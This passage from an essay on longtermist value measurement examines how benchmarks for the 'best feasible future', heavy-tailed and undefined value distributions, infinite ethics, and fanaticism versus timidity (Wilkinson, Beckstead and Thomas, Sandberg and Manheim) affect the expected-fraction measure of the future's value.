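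With those two figures, the 99.99th percentile is about 10^76 for the lognormal and 10^45 for the loguniform. A future better than 95% of the alternatives would score 10^−34 under the lognormal and 0.001 under the loguniform. Evidence about ordinary futures, or even very good ones, could not easily show which distribution is right, because the two differ most at the far end of the tail.

### Value above the benchmark

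A benchmark at the 99.99th percentile has better futures above it, and when the tail is heavy enough they contain much of the expected value. For α above 1, the average of the whole Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1). Futures above *b* contribute α/(α − 1) × *b*^(1−α) of that. Their share of the total is therefore *b*^(1−α), or

*e*^(1−1/α).

The best 1 in 10,000 futures account for 1% of all expected value at α = 2 and 43% at α = 1.1.

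*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* uses a share of this kind to ask whether people should focus on the worst futures. One test it suggests is whether the worst 1% of futures contain more than half of all expected suffering. A Pareto distribution meets this test only if its tail index is below about 1.18. The essay finds that distributions this unequal are not especially common, though not unheard of, and suggests that future suffering may be lognormally distributed because it could be the product of many independent factors. If value is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, only about 0.3% of expected value lies above the 99.99th percentile. If the standard deviation is 2, the share is about 4%.

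MacAskill and Moorhouse's exact definition counts every future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile as a best feasible future, and gives a guaranteed best feasible future a value of 1. Read literally, this gives all these futures the same value. If value follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, that would discard only 0.5% of expected value, but with α = 1.1 it would discard 39%. It makes more sense to give the value 1 only to a future exactly at the percentile and let better futures score above 1.

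If scores can exceed 1, though, the benchmark may no longer work as a target. With α = 1.0001, the average score is slightly above 1, although the median is only 0.0002. In MacAskill's comparison with survival, "perfecting" the surviving futures meant raising their average score to 1. Because the average here is already above 1, bringing it to 1 would make the future slightly worse.

### The average of the top tail

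Defining the best as the average value of the top 1 in 10,000 futures, instead of the value at that percentile, would take into account how good the futures above the percentile are. This average is the expected value of a gamble among those futures, with each weighted by its probability. A score of 0.5 would then mean that a future is as good as a coin toss between extinction and that gamble.

The top-tail average changes more smoothly than a percentile. In the example with splendid futures worth 1,000, raising their probability from 0.009% to 0.011% moved the percentile from about 10 to 1,000, while the average of the top 0.01% rises only from about 901 to 1,000. The outcome worth five times the old maximum, with a probability of 10^−1,000,000, makes practically no difference to the average.

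The top-tail average does respond to an unlikely outcome if that outcome is good enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 billion chance of a future a billion times as good as the percentile benchmark. This adds 10^−10 × 10^9 / 10^−4 = 1,000 times the percentile benchmark to the top-tail average, but has almost no effect on the percentile. Someone who trusts expected value may welcome this sensitivity, since the new outcome also adds a tenth of the percentile benchmark to expected value, but anyone who thinks such small chances should be ignored will prefer the percentile.

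For a Pareto distribution, the top-tail average is α/(α − 1) times the percentile benchmark. It is twice the benchmark at α = 2 and 11 times the benchmark at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below it is infinite, so every future with a finite value would score 0. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support a distribution for which the expected value of the future is undefined. In that case, a top-tail average may be undefined too.

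A physical limit on value would make the average finite, but could also largely determine it. Suppose the least valuable future is worth 1 and physics caps value at 10^22. With α = 1, the top-tail average is about 42 times the percentile benchmark, and a cap 1,000 times as high would raise it only to about 49 times. With α = 0.5, the average is about 20 million times the percentile benchmark, and a cap 1,000 times as high would make it about 30 times larger. Raising the cap wouldn't change the percentile benchmark for either α. So for very heavy tails, the average depends heavily on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen, much as the maximum does.

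### What the percentile does to an estimate

The choice matters even when value has a clear upper limit. The table shows results for MacAskill and Moorhouse's product model with five factors. The last column gives the ratio of gains from MacAskill's comparison of better futures with survival, again assuming an 80% chance of survival.

| Benchmark | Its value in the model | Futures reaching half of it | Average score | Ratio of gains |
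|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.28 | 5% | 0.11 | 32 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 1.6% | 0.065 | 57 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.6% | 0.049 | 78 |
| Average above the 99.99th percentile | 0.69 | 0.5% | 0.045 | 85 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.08% | 0.031 | 124 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, but when they illustrate this model they use the 99.9th, which gives a value of about 0.48 instead of 0.64. This small error affects whether the model supports their conclusion. They call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, and suggest a threshold of below 1%. The share of futures that are mostly great is 1.6% when the 99.9th percentile is used, which narrowly misses that threshold, but 0.6% when the 99.99th is used, which meets it.

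The ratio in the last column varies by a factor of about four, although only the benchmark differs between the rows. A heavy tail makes the variation larger. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and the same chance of survival, the ratio is 16 at the 99th percentile, 59 at the 99.9th and 196 at the 99.99th. MacAskill and Trammell's estimates of the average score of surviving futures run from 0.01 to 0.5. People who give different estimates may disagree about the future or may only have different benchmarks in mind, so an estimate such as 10% is hard to interpret unless the person giving it states the benchmark.

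Nobody has given a principled reason to choose the 99.99th percentile over the 99.9th or the 99.999th. Greaves accepts similar arbitrariness in her definition of an existential catastrophe, saying the "large fraction" of value it destroys could reasonably be 90% or 50% because the concept is vague. That defence works for a label like "mostly great", which nobody expects to be exact. It works less well for a ratio of 36, because a reader would naturally take that number as a fact about the two problems, even though a different percentile could have made it several times larger or smaller.

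## What if value has no upper limit?

A percentile can serve as the benchmark even if there is no best possible future to aim for. This matters because people who say that value has no upper limit may mean any of four things:

- More good things always add more value, but physics limits how much humanity can achieve.
- Value approaches a limit and never reaches it, as under the rule *n*/(*n* + 100) if there is no largest possible population.
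- Every possible future has a finite value, but those values rise without limit.
- Some possible futures are infinitely valuable.

The table gives the consequences for the measure, assuming that badness has a limit wherever goodness does.

| Situation | Best future | 99.99th percentile | Expected fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics limits value | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Value approaches a limit | Doesn't exist, but the limit can replace it | Exists | Exists |
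| Finite values rise without limit | Doesn't exist | Exists | Exists only if extreme values are rare enough |
| Some futures are infinitely valuable | May exist, but finite futures then score 0 | Exists only if there is a ranking of the futures | Infinite or undefined |

A limit that no future reaches causes little trouble for this measure. If the limit is 1 and extinction is worth 0, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50.05% chance of a future worth 0.999, with extinction otherwise. As the better future's value approaches the limit, the matching chance approaches 50%, so a score of 0.5 still makes sense.

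### Does physics set a limit?

In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that people's decisions can affect only a finite amount of value. They assume a single universe that obeys physics as we now understand it, so nothing travels faster than light and usable energy eventually runs out. They also assume that values either depend on physical facts or are limited to what physical brains can conceive of.

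The argument combines limits on space, time and information. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so we can never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. In the very distant future, matter will have decayed and nothing we do today will make any difference. A region of limited size and energy can store only a limited amount of information, which for the reachable universe is about 8.3 × 10^121 bits. The number of possible futures is therefore finite, so value has a maximum.

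But this doesn't tell us how good the best future is. Two people could agree on the complete list of possible futures but disagree about whether the best is ten times or 10^100 times as good as a typical one.

Some people think that one good is infinitely better than another, so that no number of bananas could be worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can still represent this ranking if the universe can hold only so much of each good. Suppose there can be at most nine units each of three goods, and that any amount of a higher good outweighs all the lower ones. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 then rank every combination correctly, because nine units of both lower goods add up to only 99. (The formula in the paper would give the highest good a weight of 82, which is too low, but this is easy to correct.)

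These weights may still fail when there is risk, which matters because scores depend on gambles. A 5% chance of a unit of the highest good has an expected value of 5, less than the 10 for a certain unit of the middle good, but someone who thinks the highest good infinitely better would take the gamble. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a probability is too small to matter if no possible evidence could convince a rational person that the event had happened. They put the smallest probability that matters at roughly 1 divided by a number with more than 10^122 digits. Weights large enough to favor the gamble at any probability above that minimum would be finite, but they would give any future without the highest good a score of almost exactly 0.

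The argument also depends on current physics being right. Sandberg and Manheim think it reasonable to assign a very small chance to physics allowing infinite value, though they note that new theories have more often tightened the limits than loosened them. Relativity, for example, ruled out motions that Newton's physics allowed. Carlsmith, in *On Infinite Ethics*, agrees that our influence is finite according to current science, but thinks the problem remains if there is any chance that this is wrong.

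The same doubt applies to very large finite values. Wilkinson suggests that, however large a value you name, it may be overconfident to give zero probability to the future being worth at least that much. If so, the distribution has no highest value, whatever the true limits are. This is a problem for the expected fraction only if the probabilities fall too slowly as value rises. For example, if the chance of exceeding a value halves each time the value rises by 1, values can be arbitrarily large, but the average is only about 1.4.

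### Games with no expected value

In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the prize is worth 2^*n*/*n* when *n* is odd and −2^*n*/*n* when *n* is even. The first few prizes are therefore 2, −2, 8/3 and −4, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum approaches about 0.69. If you instead take one gain and then two losses each time, it approaches 0.35, and if you take two gains and then one loss, it approaches 1.04. Reordering the terms can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

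The Agnesi game can have any value *v* as its result, with a probability density of 1/(π(1 + *v*²)). It has no expected value, even though its graph is a symmetrical hump around 0. Gains of up to 1,000 contribute about 2.2 to the calculation, gains of up to a million contribute about 4.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. The losses do the same in the other direction, so the calculation ends in infinity minus infinity. Counting every result from −*V* to *V* gives 0, but counting from −*V* to 2*V* gives about 0.22 for any large *V*.

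Wilkinson considers whether the mere possibility that somebody will one day play such a game makes the expected value of the future undefined. He isn't convinced, since we may know that nobody ever will. He also points out that treating every outcome as possible doesn't require taking every probability distribution over outcomes seriously.

### Settlements that multiply and die out

Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the far future, beyond the point where we have evidence for specific predictions. Life exists in separate settlements, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that no disaster can spread between them. Each settlement has the same yearly chance of dying out, and the same yearly chance of founding another. The amount of value, good or bad, is proportional to the settlements' combined lifespan. In the simplest version, the future is equally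 likely to be good or bad.

The model can produce enormous totals. Suppose there is one settlement at first, and each settlement is as likely to found another as to die out. The chance that any remain after *T* average settlement lifetimes is 1/(1 + *T*), and if some do, there are on average 1 + *T* of them.

So there is about a 1% chance that life lasts at least 100 lifetimes, by which time there will be roughly 100 settlements and a combined total of around 10,000 lifetimes. There is about a 0.1% chance that it lasts at least 1,000 lifetimes, with a total of around a million. Each time the probability falls tenfold, the total rises about a hundredfold. The chance of a total above *v* therefore falls as *v*^(−1/2), and the probability density falls as *v*^(−3/2).

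The exact distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game. Its density is

*a*/(*b* + |*v*|^(3/2)),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. For large *V*, the gains up to *V* contribute an amount to the expected value that grows in proportion to √*V*, so raising *V* a hundredfold makes the contribution about ten times as large. The losses mirror the gains, and the expected value is again undefined.

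The power of −3/2 requires new settlements to be exactly as likely as lost ones. Wilkinson assumes only that they are at least as likely, but by the formula in his footnote, any imbalance makes very large finite totals exponentially rare. If settlements multiply 10% faster than they die out, there is about a 9% chance that life never ends, giving infinite total value, which Wilkinson sets aside.

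Uncertainty about the rates can bring the problem back. If new settlements fall short of losses by a proportion *d*, the expected total is 1/*d* lifetimes. That is 10 lifetimes for a shortfall of 10% and 1,000 for a shortfall of 0.1%. For someone who thinks every shortfall between 0 and 10% is equally likely, the expected total is the average of 1/*d* over that range, which is infinite. The chance of a total above *v* then falls roughly as 1/*v*, as in the Agnesi game.

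The model also conflicts with Sandberg and Manheim's argument that the expansion of the universe limits how much matter settlements could ever have. In Wilkinson's model, that expansion protects settlements from each other's disasters. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be impossible but says we don't know that it is. He mentions research on whether a civilisation could create new universes, a question he considers unsettled.

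Wilkinson gives similar answers to two other doubts. The first is that some disaster might destroy every settlement at once. He replies that there is some chance that physics allows no such disaster. The second is that a future civilisation may be more likely to make its descendants happy than miserable. To account for this, he replaces the game with a "Skewed Aquila game", in which large gains are more likely than equally large losses. The tails fall at the same rate as before, so the expected value is still undefined.

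### Why a tiny chance is enough

Wilkinson's argument works even if the model is unlikely. Suppose you give the Aquila game a chance of only 10^−30 and are otherwise sure of an ordinary future. Ignoring constants, gains of up to *V* contribute about 10^−30 × √*V* to the expected value of the whole prospect. This contribution reaches 1 when *V* is 10^60 and keeps growing as *V* increases. The losses keep growing too, so the expected value is undefined however small the chance.

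If every action leaves some chance of the Aquila game, expected value theory can't rank any of them. Saving a child's life is then no better than doing nothing. Even two breakfast cereals don't count as equally good when choosing between them has no effect on the future.

The expected fraction is also undefined, because dividing an undefined number by a benchmark leaves it undefined. In MacAskill's comparison of survival with better futures, the average value of surviving futures, F, would be undefined, so he could not calculate 0.8 × F or the ratio of 36. Giving every future above the benchmark a score of 1 would make the gains finite but leave the losses infinite, so the expected score of survival would be minus infinity.

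The Aquila game has a median and a 99.99th percentile, so individual futures still have scores, and people who know the distribution can say what share of futures are mostly great. But the tail index is 0.5, so a benchmark that is ten times rarer is a hundred times as valuable. A future that scores 0.5 against the 99.99th percentile scores only 0.005 against the 99.999th.

### Can expected value theory be repaired?

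Wilkinson looks for a theory that agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist and can also rank options that involve the Aquila game. He wants it to handle ordinary choices, such as whether to save a life, reduce the risk of extinction or make a good future more likely.

Relative expectation theory compares two options percentile by percentile and averages the differences. If saving a life adds the same amount to every outcome, the difference is that amount at every percentile, so saving the life is better. But if the Aquila game is compared with certain extinction, which has value 0, the average difference is the game's expected value, which is undefined. The theory therefore gives no guidance about reducing the risk of extinction, and Wilkinson considers it inadequate.

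Weak expectation theory values a gamble at the average result of playing it many times, if that average settles on a fixed number. The average of many Agnesi games is as widely spread as the result of a single game, and the average of many Aquila games spreads wider the more you play, so the theory gives neither game a value. Wilkinson rejects this theory as well.

Wilkinson favours Invariant Value Theory. To value an option, it leaves out the best and worst outcomes, with the same small probability at each end, and averages the rest. The option's value is the limit of this average as the omitted probability shrinks to zero. The symmetric Aquila game gets a value of 0, and adding *s* to every outcome raises its value to *s*. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's principal value theory is similar, but it leaves out outcomes above *n* and below −*n* and then lets *n* grow. Wilkinson thinks this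 theory can also handle such cases, at least with an extension by Christopher Meacham.

If the benchmark is worth *b*, the symmetric game would therefore have an expected score of 0, or *s*/*b* after the improvement. But if the game is skewed towards good futures, as Wilkinson thinks likely, the average grows without limit as the omitted share shrinks. The game is then better than the benchmark, so no gamble between the benchmark and extinction can match it.

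Wilkinson extends the theory to rank skewed games against each other. The extension, Invariant Value Theory*, averages the differences between two options at each percentile, again leaving out the extremes and letting the omitted share shrink. This can show which option is better without giving either a fraction.

Two infinite gains can have a finite ratio, but the ratio depends on how we leave out the extremes. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures follow a Skewed Aquila game that is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be bad. Removing the risk of extinction and making every surviving future good would each be infinitely valuable. If we leave out all values beyond −*V* and *V*, the ratio of the second gain to the first approaches 6 as *V* grows. If we instead leave out equal probabilities at each end, as Invariant Value Theory* does, the ratio approaches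 about 2.7 as those probabilities shrink. The ratios differ because doubling the chance of good Aquila futures doubles their contribution up to any large value, but quadruples the value at any high percentile.

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Suppose one option gives a 50% chance of survival, with all surviving futures good, and another guarantees survival, with 70% of futures good. The first option is better if we cut off equal values and worse if we cut off equal probabilities. Wilkinson defends cutting off equal probabilities by arguing that a prospect spread symmetrically around some value should be worth that value. However, both methods meet this condition for the Aquila game.

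Invariant Value Theory* has two further drawbacks. It violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Wilkinson replies that other results show no theory can keep independence here without giving up something else very plausible. The theory also implies that the slightest increase in the chance of a positively skewed game is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication.

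Risk aversion is the only one of these repairs that can restore the expected fraction for skewed games. It replaces value with a curve that flattens out for very good and very bad outcomes, and ranks options by their expected height on the curve. Wilkinson's example is a square root, but that isn't flat enough if the chance of exceeding *v* falls as *v*^(−1/2). The chance that the square root exceeds *u* then falls as 1/*u*, so the expectation is still undefined. A cube root works, because the chance that it exceeds *u* falls as *u*^(−3/2).

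A future's score would then be its height on the curve divided by the benchmark's. With a cube root, a future with a thousandth of the benchmark's total value would score 0.1, and a benchmark ten times rarer would be only about 4.6 times as high on the curve. But a heavier tail could require a flatter curve, and only a curve with an upper and a lower limit would work for every distribution.

Wilkinson accepts that risk aversion would solve the problem, but he thinks Invariant Value Theory* makes it unnecessary. He also mentions the objection that people should work out the right attitude to risk from simple cases, not choose one because the future has heavy tails. If he is right that we don't need risk aversion, we can still compare actions, but we no longer have an expected fraction to measure success by.

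### Infinitely valuable futures

Some futures might have infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim point out that if one of them is the benchmark, any finite achievement scores exactly zero. If infinite futures have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, a benchmark set at the 99.99th percentile can still be finite, and ordinary futures can keep their scores. But even a tiny chance of infinite value makes the expected score infinite, or undefined if infinitely bad futures are also possible.

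The universe may already contain infinite value. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, says that according to current physics, the universe is probably infinitely large and contains infinitely many morally valuable events. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) explains why this is a problem for theories that add up all the value in the world. If the total is already infinite, saving a million lives doesn't change it.

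MacAskill avoids this by counting only the difference that life from Earth makes, which works as long as that difference is finite. Carlsmith gives two reasons why it might be infinite. New physics might let us affect infinitely many people. And on some theories of decision-making, your choice is evidence about what infinitely many people like you will choose elsewhere, so donating enough to save one life would count as saving infinitely many.

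Comparing infinite totals doesn't always give sensible answers. Carlsmith imagines infinitely many people, each with a welfare of 1, and someone who could raise them all to 2. The total is infinite either way, but the change is clearly an improvement. By the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them while nobody is worse off, that world is better.

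However, many pairs of infinite worlds remain incomparable even with this principle. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, derives this result from four assumptions: the Pareto principle, transitivity, that people in a world can swap lives, and that pairs of worlds with the same qualities must compare in the same way.

A simplified example shows how such assumptions can conflict. Suppose people differ only in whether they are happy, and they form three infinite groups. The reds are happy only in world 1, the blues are happy only in world 2, and the greens are unhappy in both.

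1. Suppose world 1 is at least as good as world 2. If the reds and blues trade places, the same pattern appears with the worlds reversed, so world 2 must also be at least as good as world 1. The two are therefore equally good.
2. Now let world 3 be the same as world 1, except that one green person is happy. Compared with world 2, there are still infinitely many people in each group, so worlds 2 and 3 must be equally good as well.
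3. By transitivity, worlds 1 and 3 are equally good. But by the Pareto principle, world 3 is better.

Assuming that world 2 is at least as good as world 1 leads to the same contradiction, so the two worlds must be incomparable.

Some theories avoid part of this problem by taking into account where people are. "Expansionist" theories add up the value inside a growing region of space and time and compare the totals as the region expands. Carlsmith objects that their verdicts depend too much on how happy and unhappy people are arranged, that they can violate the Pareto principle, and that they still leave many worlds unranked. *Infinite aggregation* (2021), Wilkinson's thesis, argues that we can still add value together even if the universe is infinite. But even if we can compare some infinite worlds, finding the 99.99th percentile requires a ranking of the futures around it, and calculating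 a score also requires a finite difference in value between the benchmark and extinction.

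## Does the measure favour long shots at enormous value?

On a linear view, a tiny chance of an enormous future can have a higher expected fraction than a guarantee of a wonderful one. Common-sense utopia fills one of the roughly 10^22 star systems within humanity's reach, so it scores about 10^−22. A gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the benchmark, and extinction otherwise, has an expected fraction of 10^−5. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected fraction must therefore prefer the gamble, which ends in extinction 99.999% of the time, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

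Many people would take that as proof that the ranking is wrong, but every known way to avoid such rankings leads to others that also seem wrong.

### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%.

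After 693 trades, the ticket is about as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, it promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night. Each trade looks excellent, but the whole series looks terrible. There are three ways to respond:

- A fanatic thinks that the last ticket really is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this "recklessness".
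- A timid person turns down one of the trades, or a similar one, because no increase in the payoff could make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Someone who gives up transitivity thinks that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

These are the only three responses. If some larger payoff could always make up for a slightly lower probability, the devil could continue until the probability was as small as he liked, and by transitivity the final ticket would be better than the first.

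Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject transitivity. The usual objection is that other people could exploit them. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, might pay a little for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair to take the idea more seriously in light of their paradox. Giving it up would leave the fraction undefined, because transitivity is one of the four conditions von Neumann and Morgenstern require for the value function used to calculate it.

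Ranking prospects by expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit and to timidity if it has one. Without a limit, for any sure good and any probability *p*, some other good is worth more than 1/*p* times as much, so a chance *p* of getting it has the higher expected value. If there is a limit, a sure good worth 90% of it is better than any gamble with less than a 90% chance of success.

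### Three ways to score a gamble

Dividing every value by the benchmark divides every expected value by the same number, so it changes no ranking, even though the measure may look bounded because a fraction usually lies between 0 and 1. The definition of fanaticism in Wilkinson (2022), *In Defense of Fanaticism*, applies to whatever scale represents the values, so rescaling them does not avoid fanaticism.

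Capping scores at 1 does change rankings, because it turns the measure into a bounded value function. Another rule is to rank prospects by their chance of a mostly-great future rather than by their scores. The table compares these rules on a linear view. In options B and C, humanity goes extinct if the gamble fails.

| Option | Expected fraction | Expected capped score | Chance of a mostly-great future |
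|---|---|---|---|
| A: common-sense utopia for certain | 10^−22 | 10^−22 | 0 |
| B: a 10^−5 chance of the benchmark | 10^−5 | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
| C: a 10^−9 chance of a future a million times as good as the benchmark | 10^−3 | 10^−9 | 10^−9 |

The expected fraction ranks C first, then B, then A. The other two rules both rank B first, then C, then A.

Capping the score therefore removes the advantage of option C's enormous prize, but common-sense utopia still comes last. Under a cap, a guaranteed future is certain to rank above a gamble only if the gamble's chance of success is lower than the future's score. The cap thus rules out fanaticism in the strict sense but still allows extreme long shots. A future that scores 0.3 always ranks above a gamble with less than a 30% chance of success, but common-sense utopia ranks below any gamble with more than a 10^−22 chance of reaching the benchmark.

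Suppose the devil starts with common-sense utopia and makes the future ten times as good with each trade. Someone who maximizes the expected fraction accepts every trade the devil can offer, while someone who maximizes the capped score stops after 22, with a 97.8% chance of reaching the benchmark.

Ranking options by their chance of a mostly-great future is worse than ranking them by expected fraction, because it ignores every improvement below the threshold. If common-sense utopia were a billion times as good, its chance of counting as mostly great would still be 0, the same as for extinction. Even a 10^−100 chance of the benchmark would rank above a guaranteed common-sense utopia, although the long shot has a far lower expected fraction. Above the threshold, the rule is extremely cautious, ranking a guaranteed score of 0.5 above a 99% chance of the benchmark.

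A cap also makes the ranking depend on the benchmark. Suppose we cap scores but set the benchmark to the future in option C, which is a million times as valuable as the old benchmark. Option C still has an expected score of 10^−9, but option B's falls to 10^−11, so C now ranks first. If value follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, moving the benchmark from the 99.99th percentile to the 99.99999th would raise its value a millionfold, so an arbitrary choice of percentile would determine which long shot to take.

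### The price of timidity

The cap is a form of timidity, and timid theories have their own problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems much better. We then make a similar change, so that a win saves 100,000 lives 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 changes, a win saves 10^1,003 lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise.

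A timid person might think the final raffle is no better than the original, because its chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. That person must object to at least one change along the way, even though each change means that a win will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst one fewer.

Timidity can also make the best choice depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our descendants in distant galaxies will build a future worth 1 whatever we do, and otherwise they will build nothing. We can choose between two projects:

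- The first adds a trillion times the value of the benchmark, but only if the distant settlers succeed.
- The second adds a future worth 1, with a probability of 10^−13, and only if they fail.

The first project offers a trillion times as much value as the second, with a trillion times the probability. But if the settlers succeed, the score is already at the cap, so the first project adds nothing to it and the second ranks higher.

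Bounded value can justify strange caution even when no probability is small. If 10^10 years of happy life are almost as good as any life can be, then 10^80 years are only trivially better. Someone who accepts this could prefer a coin toss between 10^10 happy years and an hour of misery to a coin toss between 10^80 happy years and an hour and one second of misery.

The measure can also recommend odd long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that life was also wonderful in the past, but cannot completely rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the historians are right, the total value of the world, including its past, is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The measure could therefore rank a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, above one that helps everyone if the theory is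 false.

Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by ignoring very unlikely outcomes. Ignoring chances below one in a million would rank option B first, then A, then C. But we can divide almost any outcome into versions that are each very unlikely. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, and a rule that ignored all of them would ignore the ten years.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by using a prospect's best and worst outcomes, up to a threshold probability, only to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10^80 good lives, if it is just below the threshold, is no better than a chance just above it of creating one good life.

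### The price of fanaticism

The St Petersburg game is a problem for fanatics. As in the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, but the prize after *n* tosses is always 2^*n*. The chance of each prize is 1/2^*n*, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Every prize is finite, so by expected value the game is better than any prize it could give.

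Suppose you have tickets for two separate games. Whatever you win in the first, you would rather have a fresh ticket than your winnings. But before you played, the first ticket was as good as a fresh one. This violates the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic faces this problem, even one who rejects expected value theory. Given any good *x*₀, fanaticism implies that there is a good *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of *x*₁ is better than getting *x*₀ for certain, a good *x*₂ such that a 1/4 chance of *x*₂ is better than getting *x*₁ for certain, and so on. A game with a 1/2^*n* chance of each *x*ₙ is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of *x*₂ alone, so it is better than getting *x*₁ for certain. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other prize.

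The AI researcher Paul Christiano derives a contradiction from even weaker assumptions in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. He doesn't assume that people can compare all prospects, or even that their preferences are transitive. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of a prize worth 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on.

1. Replace each outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. The 1 becomes an even chance of 3, for example, and "nothing" becomes an even chance of 1.
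2. Each replacement is an improvement, because every prize is more than twice as good as the one before. If improving every outcome improves a lottery, the new lottery is better than the old one.
3. The new lottery still has a 1/2 chance of nothing. Its chance of 1 is half of 1/2, its chance of 3 is half of 1/4, and so on. These are the original probabilities, so the lottery is better than itself.

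Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to reject unbounded utilities. Several commenters preferred to restrict which lotteries a theory has to rank, arguing that nobody will ever face a lottery like this one if enormous values are unlikely enough. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about how many happy people there could be already seem to have the same shape as this lottery. Whether he is right depends on how heavy the tail is. If value follows a power law with a tail index above 1, its expected value is finite and the restriction is reasonable.

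Fanatics must also value any chance of an infinite good above any finite good, because they already prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite good to a sure thing, and an infinite good would be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and might never stop.

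Today, fanatics might still choose the same actions as other people, since a flourishing civilization would be better placed to find infinite value if it exists. But their reasons would be strange. A fanatic's main reason to avoid smoking might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give them infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would hardly matter.

### Is fanaticism still the better choice?

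Wilkinson argues that a tiny chance of enormous value can be better than a certain but modest good. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, you can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or instead fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^100 that your donation to the research would make infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the nets, but he concludes that the research is better.

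He distrusts intuitions about small probabilities because people often treat such probabilities as zero. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People can be careless about small risks, but that doesn't show that the intuition against betting on a chance of 1 in 10^100 is wrong.

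The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value is a poor policy for someone who lives only once, because one life is too short for unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson finds this more convincing for a person's own well-being than for morality. How well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, so if they all took such gambles, some of the gambles might succeed.

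Wilkinson also argues that multiplying every value in two prospects by the same number shouldn't change which is better. The capped score violates this principle. An even chance of 1 has a higher expected score than a guaranteed 0.1, but if every value is ten times as large, the guaranteed 1 has a higher expected score than the even chance of 10.

Someone could pass the test and still reject fanaticism, but only by saying that, at some tiny probability, a good is never better than a certain good, however large the first and however small the second. They would then have to accept that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an astronomical good at the lower probability is no better than a negligible good at the higher one.

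This argument assumes that we can measure value without gambles, for example by counting equally happy lives. If gambles define the scale, as they do for the fraction, a defender of bounded value can reject the test. When the limit is 1, no future is ten times as good as one worth 0.5, so value can't be scaled up that far.

### The Indus Valley and the bonus coin

Wilkinson's last argument doesn't rely on scaling. Suppose you reject fanaticism and think a one-in-a-million chance of a good worth a billion is no better than a guaranteed good worth 1. The world's total value also depends on how life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which your choice can't affect. Suppose your uncertainty about this has the same shape as the Agnesi game's payoff distribution, but is a million times as wide.

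The gamble is then at least as likely as the guarantee to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. This is called stochastic dominance, and almost everyone agrees that an option that dominates another in this way is better. The gamble is therefore the better choice.

But years of research might tell you exactly how valuable life in the Indus Valley was. Any figure would add the same amount to both options, so you would again think the gamble no better than the other option. You would therefore have to choose the gamble now while knowing that any discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. You could avoid it by letting a known amount added to both options change their ranking, but then your choice would depend on what actually happened in the Indus Valley.

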